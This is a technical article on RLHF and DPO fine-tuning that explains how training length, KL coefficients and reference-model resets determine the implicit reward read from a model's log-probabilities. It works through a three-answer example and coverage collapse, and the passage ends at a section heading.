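# Early stopping as an implicit KL budget in language-model fine-tuning

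## The KL coefficient and the reward implied by a fine-tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers usually train one on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally fine-tune it towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for the last stage. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and simpler method, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves and needs no separate reward model.

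Early stopping and a KL penalty both aim to limit how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point. A reward model only approximates what people want, and it is most accurate on text similar to its training data, so a language model that moves too far can get high scores for poor text. The usual control is the KL coefficient β, which sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of movement. But many runs end after a set number of steps, long before the model reaches the balance between reward and movement that β implies. The length of training then determines how far the model moves, and the β in the configuration file (the "nominal β") may be a poor guide to the result.

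In the terms of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy: a rule π that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it stood when fine-tuning began. For a single response, the log-ratio

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

measures how much fine-tuning has changed its probability. Zero means no change, and 0.69 means that the probability has doubled. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model is the average log-ratio over responses that the fine-tuned model itself produces, in units of nats when the logarithms are natural. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, shows how engineers estimate it: they sample responses from the model in training, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and take the difference.

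### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At β = 0.1, one more nat of KL is worth accepting only if it brings at least 0.1 more reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts with the case of no penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward measures human preferences perfectly.

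With the penalty, the best policy has a simple formula. Fix a prompt and multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. The products no longer sum to one, so divide them by their sum, Z(x):

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put this expression for r into the objective and the π_ref terms cancel:

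J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective therefore has exactly one maximiser, the regularised optimum π*, and any other policy π scores β × KL(π ‖ π*) lower. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) give the derivation line by line. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula for π* to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s.

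Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-regularised optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On their account, fine-tuning involves choosing a target distribution and then approximating it, and either step can fail. β is part of the choice of target, while the number of training steps is part of the approximation, so there is no obvious reason why one should be able to substitute for the other.

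Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible answers, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and that β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Probability at the optimum | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.312 | −0.65 |
| B | 0.35 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.495 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.192 | 1.35 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.921. Expected reward rises from 0.45 under the reference model to 0.88 at the optimum, with a KL of 0.227 nats. C has the highest reward but is still the least likely answer, because its probability under the reference model is so low. At β = 2 the optimum stays closer to the reference, with a KL of 0.051 nats. At β = 0.5 the KL is 0.942 nats and C becomes the most likely answer. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1 and the KL approaches log 20, about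 3.00 nats.

### Reading the reward back from the model

The logarithm taken in the derivation also runs the other way. Given a policy that is the regularised optimum, one can recover the reward from the log-probabilities of two models:

r(x,y) = β × log-ratio + β log Z(x).

In the example, adding log Z = 0.65 to the three log-ratios returns the rewards 0, 1 and 2. For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The implicit reward therefore omits the Z(x) term and is the nominal β times the log-ratio.

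Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences between responses and the same optimum. They then prove that, for a known β and a reference model that gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals β times a log-ratio. The implicit reward therefore recovers differences between responses to the same prompt, but the missing term prevents comparisons between prompts. For example, an implicit reward of 2 for an answer to one question and 1 for an answer to another does not show that the first answer is better.

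The scale of the reward also depends on β. The optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so rewards of 0, 10 and 20 at β = 10 give exactly the policy in the table. Someone who has both models but does not know β can recover the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not the absolute sizes. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and mistaking one value for the other changes every inferred reward difference by a factor of five.

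### From the inversion to the DPO loss

DPO turns the same identity into a training method. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which a rater prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability

σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Only a difference of rewards within one prompt appears here, so β log Z(x) cancels when the inverted formula replaces each reward. Write Δ for the preference margin, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. The probability of the rater's choice becomes σ(βΔ), and making the observed choices as likely as possible means minimising the average of

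−log σ(βΔ).

This is the DPO loss. At the optimum in the example, B's margin over A is 1, which corresponds to raters choosing B in 73 per cent of comparisons. C's margin over A is 2, which corresponds to raters choosing C in 88 per cent.

No term in this loss measures the KL divergence, and β appears only as the multiplier of Δ. Lambert nevertheless says that β explicitly sets the KL in DPO, reasoning that the gradient steps lead exactly to the solution β defines. That is true of an ideal run, but a short run over a finite set of comparisons may end elsewhere, and on such data the margins can keep growing for as long as training continues.

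### Penalties, KL thresholds and step counts

A penalty with a fixed β is one way to hold a model near its reference. Another is to pick a target KL and adjust β during training, as Lambert recounts the first RLHF work on language models did. A controller raised β by at most 2 per cent per update when the measured KL was above the target, and lowered it by at most as much when the KL was below. β was therefore an outcome of training, and runs with different random seeds ended with the same KL budget, meaning the amount of KL divergence that a run may use or ends up using.

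Developers can also leave the penalty out and stop the run when the measured KL reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this as an implicit form of KL regularisation and argues that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with early stopping. Part of its evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a penalty affected the reward they used as ground truth much as early stopping would. They warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

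The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of steps, regardless of the KL. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, includes summarisation experiments in which every run of a one-billion-parameter model lasts 1,500 steps. Some recent recipes have no KL penalty, and Lambert lists those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 language models and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. He also shows a public training run of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with β = 0, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL rose and then fluctuated. Without a penalty to pull the policy back towards the reference, the number of steps matters a great deal, as do the learning rate and any limits the algorithm places on each update.

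A penalty and a hard limit on KL look like different problems, but they have the same solutions. Let π_β be the optimum under a penalty β. Since π_β maximises the penalised objective, every other policy π satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ E_πβ[r] + β × (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)).

If π uses no more KL than π_β, the last term is zero or negative, and π cannot have the higher expected reward. So π_β is also the best policy within a hard limit equal to its own KL, an argument that *Advanced Policies* (2020) sets out. The converse holds too. In the example the optimum's KL falls smoothly from 3.00 nats to zero as β rises from zero, so every limit in between picks out one β: a limit of 0.227 nats selects β = 1, and a limit of 0.942 nats selects β = 0.5. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the solution under a hard limit is unique and is the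 reference model tilted by reward, with the strength of the tilt chosen so that the KL equals the limit. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) contains a similar proof. Sweeping the coefficient therefore traces the best attainable trade-off between reward and KL, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out. (Both 2026 papers write β for the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so a larger β in them means a weaker penalty.)

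Yang and colleagues limit the KL on each prompt separately, so the matching β varies from prompt to prompt. A single β for all prompts corresponds to a limit on the average KL, which lets the policy diverge more from the reference model on prompts where doing so increases reward more.

A run stopped at a KL threshold returns whichever policy it has reached when its KL crosses the threshold, and a different optimiser may cross at a different policy. Solving the problem with a hard KL limit would instead give the best policy within the limit, which the stopped run may not have found.

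### When the run has not converged

The inversion assumes that the policy is the regularised optimum for the nominal β. A run that stops early has not reached that policy, although under ideal conditions it reaches the regularised optimum for some other β. This mismatch does not show in the formula's output. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any policy that gives every response some probability is the optimum for some reward. Multiplying any checkpoint's log-ratios by β therefore gives a coherent reward function, whether or not it resembles the one used in training.

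Two methods with the same optimum can still produce different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two ways of loosening the KL constraint in stages. One periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, while the other keeps the original reference and divides β by the stage number. Both have the same optimum at every stage if the earlier stages converged, but resetting the reference model performed better in the experiment.

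*Conditioning Predictive Models* also doubts that the convergence result of Korbak and colleagues carries over to early stopping, but says the difference may matter little in practice. That may well be true of the quality of a model's responses, but inferring a reward from its log-probabilities is more sensitive to the difference. Two hypothetical early-stopped runs in the three-answer example, both with a nominal β of 1, illustrate this.

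Suppose the first run stops at probabilities of 0.457, 0.440 and 0.104. The implicit reward puts B above A by 0.5 and C above B by 0.5, but both true gaps are 1. Multiplying the log-ratios by 2 instead of 1 corrects both gaps, so the error is one of scale. The policy's effective temperature is 2, the number by which its log-ratios must be multiplied to give the training reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

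Suppose the second run stops at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Its implicit gaps are 0.54 and 0.44. No single multiplier turns both into 1, so this error is a distortion. The second policy has almost the same KL as the first, 0.053 nats against 0.051, and its expected reward is within 0.001 of the best attainable at that KL. A developer who tracked only reward and KL would therefore not detect the distortion.

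## When training length and the KL coefficient are interchangeable

Mirror descent is a training method whose implicit reward is wrong only in scale, wherever the run stops. It starts from the reference model. Each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), where r is the reward and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)) / Z_t(x).

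The factors from successive steps multiply, so after t steps

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(ηt r(x,y)),

where ∝ means equal up to a factor that all responses to the prompt share. The regularised optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so the two policies are identical when β = 1/(ηt). If the step size changes during training, the cumulative step size S (the sum of the learning rates over all steps taken) replaces ηt, and β = 1/S.

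This run has no KL penalty, but the policy it reaches at S is exactly the one that maximises reward minus 1/S times the KL. Doubling the training length at a constant step size therefore has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient. The number of steps determines the target here, whereas Korbak and colleagues separated choosing a target from approximating it.

The table applies the update to the three-answer example, with η = 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

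| Steps | S | Equivalent β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.457 | 0.440 | 0.104 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.312 | 0.495 | 0.192 | 0.227 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.437 | 0.461 | 0.942 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.954 | 2.72 |

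Ten steps reproduce the optimum for β = 1. Five steps give the early-stopped policy from the previous section, whose effective temperature is 1/S = 2. The steps do not need to be small for the match to hold, since a single step of size 1 also reaches the optimum for β = 1.

### Other names for the same update

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) traces this update through several literatures. In online learning it is the multiplicative weights rule, which raises the weight of options that have earned high rewards. It is also the exact solution of one round of a PPO variant that replaces the usual clipping with a KL penalty towards the previous policy, π_t. That round maximises the expected advantage minus (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_t), where the advantage is the reward minus its average under π_t. Subtracting the average doesn't change the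 solution, because the average is the same for every response and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The update is also the natural policy gradient for a policy stored as a table, with one adjustable score per response and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Natural gradients measure the size of a step by how much the policy changes, rather than by how much the parameters change, as ordinary gradients do. A natural gradient step adds η times each response's advantage to its score. An ordinary gradient step would also multiply each addition by the response's current probability, so the run would leave this path.

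The equality is exact because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. The slope of expected reward with respect to a response's probability is that response's reward, so every step pushes in the same direction. With a curved objective, the direction changes as the policy moves, and the correspondence is only approximate. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020) cites a proof that the successive policies of mirror descent stay close to the solutions of penalised problems when a suitable rule matches step counts to penalties. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) relies on the approximate version in a statistical estimation problem, where running mirror descent to convergence gives the maximum-likelihood estimate and stopping early gives a better estimate, close to the Bayesian average. The paper attributes the improvement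 to an implicit entropy penalty.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact formula to bound how far a stopped run falls short of the highest possible reward. The shortfall is at most log(C)/S, where C is the number of samples the reference model needs, on average, to produce a best response. In the example C is 20, so the bound is 3.00 at S = 1 and 0.60 at S = 5. The actual shortfalls are 1.12 and 0.05. The bound holds because the stopped policy maximises the penalised objective with β = 1/S, so its penalised score is at least that of a policy that always gives the best response, which is the highest reward minus a KL penalty of log(20)/S.

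### Adding a penalty

Most RLHF runs have both a KL coefficient and a limited number of steps. With a penalty, mirror descent follows the slope of E[r] − β KL. For a given response, that slope is its reward minus β times its current log-ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio after t steps and leave out the constants:

ℓ_{t+1} = ℓ_t + η(r − βℓ_t) = (1 − ηβ) ℓ_t + ηr.

Each step shrinks the existing log-ratio by a factor of 1 − ηβ and then adds ηr. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes the Nash-MD algorithm, which performs the same shrinkage on the probabilities. It raises the current policy to the power 1 − ηβ, multiplies the result by the reference model raised to the power ηβ, and takes its next mirror descent step from that mixture.

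Since ℓ_0 = 0, the contributions form a geometric series, which sums to

ℓ_t = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t) r/β + a constant for the prompt.

The log-ratio is therefore still a multiple of the reward, and the effective temperature is

β / (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t).

If β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, then ηβ = 0.01. After 10 steps, the effective temperature is 0.1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 1.05, more than ten times the nominal value of 0.1. It falls to 0.158 after 100 steps and takes 460 steps to come within 1 per cent of the nominal value. The next table compares this run with two others at the same step size.

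| Steps | Effective temperature, no penalty | Effective temperature, β = 0.01 | Effective temperature, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.158 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.100 |

At 10 steps the KL coefficient hardly matters, since raising β tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, would change the effective temperature by about 4 per cent. While βS is well below 1, the effective temperature is roughly 1/S + β/2, and 1/S is much the larger term. The effective temperature approaches β only when the number of steps is well beyond 1/(ηβ), which is 100 steps for β = 0.1 and 1,000 for β = 0.01.

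Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the penalty has no effect on the first natural gradient step from the reference model, because the KL divergence has zero slope there. The formula likewise gives 1/η at t = 1 for any β. They also use an earlier result for problems with many successive decisions, which bounds the largest gap in log-probability between the current policy and the regularised optimum by a constant times (1 − ηβ)^t. For a single decision, each step multiplies the gap by exactly 1 − ηβ, so if ηβ = 1 the first step reaches the optimum.

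Stopping early shrinks the reward gaps read from the model. At 10 steps with β = 0.1, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.956, so B's implicit reward is only 0.096 higher than A's, while the true gap is 1. At 100 steps the implicit gap is 0.63. The relative sizes of the gaps are correct throughout, and only their scale is wrong.

For 0 < ηβ < 1, a penalised run follows the same path of regularised optima as an unpenalised run, but more slowly, and never passes the optimum for its nominal β. At η = 0.1, reaching an effective temperature of 0.2 takes 50 steps without a penalty and 69 steps with β = 0.1. Both runs then have the same probabilities, so they have used the same KL budget.

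### Moving the reference model

Some training recipes periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath does this when it retrains the reward model, and ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 do it at intervals.

Suppose that each stage runs until it converges. The first, with coefficient β₁, ends at a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β₁). The next takes that policy as its reference and multiplies it by exp(r/β₂), which gives

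π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y) × (1/β₁ + 1/β₂)), up to rescaling.

When the reference policy is reset between stages, the reciprocals of the stages' KL coefficients add. Four stages at β = 0.4 therefore give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, because 4/0.4 = 1/0.1. This is mirror descent with a step size of 1/β per stage. It also explains why resetting the reference had the same optimum as dividing β by the stage number in the gradient regularisation experiments described earlier.

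Resets therefore cause a scale error in the opposite direction from early stopping. An analyst who compares the final policy with the original reference and multiplies by the nominal 0.4 will overestimate every reward gap by a factor of four. Comparing the final policy with the reference used in the last stage gives the right gaps, provided that stage converged.

If the stages stop early, the reciprocals of their effective temperatures add instead. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, ten stages of 10 steps end at an effective temperature of 0.105. A single run of 100 steps ends at 0.158 with the penalty and at 0.100 without it. Frequent resets remove most of the penalty's effect, and resetting after every step removes all of it.

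Real training can only approximate each stage. Huang and colleagues prove that if every stage ends close enough to its target in KL divergence, the final policy's reward shortfall is at most log(2C)/S. They also prove that for most prompts the policy always stays at least half as likely as the original model to produce a best response. Neither result ensures that log-ratios stay proportional to reward for every response, because a response with a tiny probability contributes little to a KL divergence even when its log-ratio is far from the target.

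One family of methods targets the mirror descent step directly by fitting (1/η) times the log-ratio to the reward with a squared-error loss. The target is exact only if the method subtracts the right constant for each prompt, (1/η) log Z_t(x), from the reward. Kimi K2 subtracts the average reward instead, and Huang and colleagues show that even a perfect fit may then miss the target. In the three-answer example with η = 1, the best fit puts B above A by 0.88 and C above B by 0.77, although the true gaps are equal. With η = 0.1, both gaps are within half a per cent of their true value. Rebel avoids the problem by fitting the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the constant.

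### Updates to individual tokens

So far each response has had its own score, but a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the probability of each token given the text before it. Lang and colleagues note that the theory of sequential decisions covers this case if each token is treated as an action and the text before it as the state.

Define the value V(s) of a partial response s as the reward that the current policy would earn on average by completing it. If the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of a token is the value after the token minus the value before it. The advantages along a response of n tokens then telescope:

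(V(s₁) − V(x)) + (V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + … + (r(x,y) − V(s_{n−1})) = r(x,y) − V(x).

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward of the whole response minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every response to it. With a discount factor below 1, the intermediate values would no longer cancel.

In the example, suppose the first token decides between A and "not A", and after "not A" a second token decides between B and C. The prompt has value 0.45 under the reference model. After "not A", the policy chooses B seven times out of eight, so that partial response has value 1.125. The token "not A" therefore has an advantage of 0.675, and the tokens for B and C have advantages of −0.125 and 0.875. The advantages sum to 0.55 for B and 1.55 for C, which are their rewards minus the prompt's value of 0.45.

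Token-level mirror descent multiplies each token's probability by exp(η × advantage) and rescales at every position. The exponentials multiply to the same product as in the whole-response update, but the rescaling factors differ slightly because they depend on the preceding text. Each factor's logarithm is approximately η²/2 times the variance of the advantages at that position. A run of length S takes S/η steps, so the accumulated discrepancy is proportional to ηS and vanishes as the steps become small. In the example, the whole-response update produces a gap of 1 between the log-ratios of B and A. The token-level update produces a gap of 0.930 with one step of size 1 and 0.992 with ten steps of size 0.1.

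The KL penalty can also be split between tokens, because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Lang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two policies over whole sequences is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The effective-temperature formula therefore also holds for token-level training with small steps.

### How fast the KL divergence grows

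On the unpenalised path, KL = S × E_S[r] − log Z(S), where E_S is the average under the policy at cumulative step size S. The derivative of log Z(S) is E_S[r], and the derivative of E_S[r] is the variance of the reward under the current policy. Differentiating the KL therefore leaves

dKL/dS = S × Var_S(r).

Early in training the variance is close to its value under the reference model, so

KL ≈ ½ S² Var_ref(r).

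In the example, the variance is 0.3475. At S = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.0017 nats and the true value is 0.0018. At S = 1, it gives 0.174 and the true value is 0.227. At S = 5, it gives 4.34, which is impossible because the KL cannot exceed log 20, or about 3.0 nats. At small S, expected reward rises in proportion to S and the KL grows in proportion to S², so the gain in reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL.

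If training updates all prompts equally often, they share one S but use different amounts of KL. Early in training, a prompt whose rewards have four times the variance uses about four times as much KL. Stopping after a set number of steps therefore corresponds to a single β for all prompts, not a separate KL limit for each.

Almost any smooth training path makes the KL grow quadratically, so quadratic growth does not confirm that a run is following this path. In the general expansion given by Hsu and colleagues, a small change Δθ in the parameters produces a KL of about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. If a run moves in a steady direction at a steady speed, Δθ is proportional to the number of steps, and the KL is proportional to the square of that number. A policy that drifted towards longer answers regardless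 of reward would show the same curve. The approximately quadratic growth that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured is compatible with the exact case but is not evidence for it.

The learning-rate schedule can also hide the pattern. During a linear warm-up, the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number, so S grows as the square of the number of steps and the KL as the fourth power. A stricter test is to plot the log-ratios of several responses to one prompt against their rewards. In the exact case, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is one over the effective temperature.

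### What the exact case assumes

The derivation assumes exact gradients, an update to every response at every step, no parameters shared between responses, and a fixed reward. Language-model training violates most of these assumptions, though some violations matter more than others.

Real runs estimate gradients from a small sample of responses to each prompt. Huang and colleagues note that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the basic policy-gradient estimate is zero for any batch without a correct answer. Even if the policy were an exact table of probabilities, responses outside the sample would keep their probabilities relative to one another for that step, whatever their rewards. Uneven sampling of prompts causes a milder problem. If one prompt receives five updates of size 0.1 and another receives ten, their effective temperatures are 2 and 1. The implicit reward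 is then correct up to scale within each prompt, but the scale differs between prompts.

Training can stay on the path of regularised optima even when responses share parameters. Huang and colleagues analyse policies in which each response has a fixed list of features and a single set of weights scores them. If the reward is itself a weighted sum of the same features, the regularised optimum is the reference weights plus 1/β times the reward's weights. A natural gradient step adds η times the reward's weights, so the run stays exactly on the path even though every update affects many responses. If the features cannot express the reward, the model cannot represent the exact update. Hsu and colleagues describe the KL-penalised PPO step in that case as a projection onto the nearest policy the model can represent, measured by KL divergence. The resulting log-ratios cannot all be proportional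 to the reward, so the error includes a distortion.

Changing the reward during training also changes what the log-ratio represents. In the multiplicative weights rule that Hsu and colleagues present, the payoff can vary between rounds, and the log-ratio is the sum of each round's payoff times its step size. If a developer replaces the reward model halfway through an unpenalised run with equal step sizes, the log-ratio weights the old and new rewards equally. With a KL penalty, the later reward counts for more because each step shrinks the contributions of earlier steps. In the preference-based algorithms that Lang and colleagues study, the payoff changes at every step because it is the probability of beating a version of the current policy.

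## How ordinary gradient steps distort the implicit reward

Language-model training uses ordinary gradients rather than natural ones, so a run that stops early is usually off the path of regularised optima. This happens mainly because some responses are much rarer than others. A policy-gradient run samples responses to a prompt and changes the log-probability of each one in proportion to its advantage. If the best response is 5 per cent of the samples, it gets only about 5 per cent of the direct updates.

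For a softmax table, which has one adjustable score per response, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the exact update. A step of size η changes the score of response y by

η × π(y|x) × (r(x,y) − average reward under π).

Mirror descent makes the same change without the factor π(y|x).

### Rare responses and reversed rankings

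In the three-answer example, the average reward under the reference model is 0.45, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.45, 0.55 and 1.55. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 gives score changes of −0.27, +0.1925 and +0.0775 per unit of step size. B's score rises about two and a half times as much as C's, although C's reward is twice B's. The implicit reward therefore ranks B above C for any nominal β.

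The next table continues this run with exact gradients, a step size of 1 and no KL penalty. The last two columns give the gaps between log-ratios. These gaps would be equal on the ideal path.

| Steps | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward | B's log-ratio minus A's | C's log-ratio minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
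| 1 | 0.489 | 0.453 | 0.058 | 0.57 | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.172 | 0.756 | 0.072 | 0.90 | 2.02 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.816 | 0.099 | 1.01 | 2.80 | −0.16 |
| 12 | 0.073 | 0.803 | 0.124 | 1.05 | 2.93 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.330 | 0.626 | 1.58 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 30 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.944 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 4.99 |

The ranking stays wrong for the first 11 steps, while expected reward more than doubles. At step 20 the gaps happen to be almost equal, and the policy is close to the regularised optimum for β = 0.39. At step 30 C's lead over B is 2.5 times B's lead over A, so the distortion has reversed.

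More training does not remove the distortion. Once C dominates, A's score falls at a rate of about twice A's probability and B's at a rate of about B's probability, so the two scores fall at the same rate only when B is twice as likely as A. The gap between their log-ratios therefore approaches log 2 + log(0.60/0.35), or 1.23, while C's lead over B grows without limit. A converged run with a KL penalty would end with both gaps equal to 1/β.

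The ordinary gradient also uses more KL than the regularised optimum to reach the same expected reward. By step 5 the run has reached an expected reward of 0.90 with a KL of 0.394 nats, while the regularised optimum with that expected reward has a KL of about 0.25 nats.

Early in training, the log-ratio reflects how common a response was as well as how good it is. Two responses with the same reward get different implicit rewards if the reference model produces one more often. The more common one gets a higher implicit reward if both are better than average, and a lower one if both are worse.

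A low probability for the best response can also stall the whole run. Mei and colleagues prove that the gradient is at least as large as the best action's probability times the remaining shortfall in reward. In their example, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the best action has a small probability p and the other two share the rest almost equally, the shortfall is nearly 1, but the gradient's length is at most 1.5p. Any such guarantee must therefore depend on p.

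Small differences in the starting policy can therefore matter a great deal. In another of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The run converges quickly from starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but behaves quite differently when the first two probabilities are swapped. The first step then raises the score of the second-best action more than four times as much as that of the best.

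### Coverage collapse

In the three-answer example, C's probability never falls, even while its implicit reward is too low. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the best response becomes far less likely during training although expected reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse. They define coverage as the average number of samples a policy needs to produce a best response, so higher coverage is worse.

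Their construction has one prompt and a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6, so the base model needs only six samples, on average, to produce it. The second-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3. About 1/ε other responses have zero reward and share the remaining half of the probability equally.

With ε = 0.001, there are 1,000 worthless responses. The first step raises the best response's score by 0.0835 per unit of step size and the second-best's by 0.166. Each worthless response's score falls by only 0.00025, because each is so rare. As the second-best response becomes more common, its updates grow, and its rising score takes probability from every other response, including the best one. A response loses probability whenever its score rises by less than the probability-weighted average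 of all the score changes, and the best response soon meets that condition. In the three-answer example, a single bad answer held most of the probability, so its score fell quickly and C did not have to compete in this way.

Huang and colleagues prove that before the policy can settle within ε of the highest reward, its coverage must reach a value between

(1/7) exp(1/(4√ε)) and 3 exp(1/(4√ε)).

For ε = 0.001, the number of samples needed rises from 6 to between about 390 and 8,100. For ε = 0.0001, it exceeds ten billion. Expected reward increases at every step of this phase. Recovery is slow because the best response is now so rare that the gradient barely changes its score. At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, 0.2, the run needs at least 57 billion steps when ε = 0.0001. These results use exact gradients and no shared parameters, so neither sampling noise nor interference between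 responses causes them.

The loss in reward is small, since a policy that always gives the second-best response falls only 3ε short of the maximum, but the distortion of the implicit reward is much larger. The bounds in the proof let us calculate the log-ratios at the end of the collapse phase. For ε = 0.001, the second-best response's log-ratio is about 7.9 above that of a worthless response, while the best response's is at most 2.5 above it. The true rewards are 0.997 for the second-best response, 1 for the best and 0 for the worthless one. Someone who stopped the run there and read rewards from the log-probabilities would conclude that the best response was much worse than the second-best, and perhaps hardly better than a worthless one.

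A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The converged policy can be within ε of the highest reward only if β is at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.002 when ε = 0.001. A penalty that weak has little effect until the log-ratios are large. The update also multiplies the penalty's effect on each response by that response's current probability, as it does the reward's, so once the best response has become rare, the penalty can restore it only slowly.

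Periodic resets of the reference model allow a much stronger penalty, because each stage needs to make only a small improvement. Huang and colleagues show that, with a strong enough penalty and rewards that are weighted sums of the policy's features, no response is more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under the stage's target as under the current policy. The gradient then stays informative about every response the target favours. The number of steps their method needs grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, rather than exponentially in 1/√ε.

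They illustrate the difference with a milder case, designed to make the collapse easy to see. The two best responses have rewards of 1 and 0.8, the better one starts with a probability of 1/16, and there are 100 worthless responses.

| Reference model | β | Steps to an expected reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

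The fixed-reference run and the run with a reset every 100 steps were moving toward similar policies. The run with resets had completed 29 stages when it reached 0.99. The reciprocals of those stages' coefficients sum to about 23, close to the fixed-reference run's 1/β of 23.6. If every stage converges, resets leave only the scale error described earlier. Resetting after every step would not help, because only the plain gradient would remain.

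The theorem describes a worst case, in which the second-best response approaches the best as ε shrinks. Huang and colleagues expect the same collapse in noisier and more complex training, but their demonstrations use small tables, not language models.

### Features that many responses share

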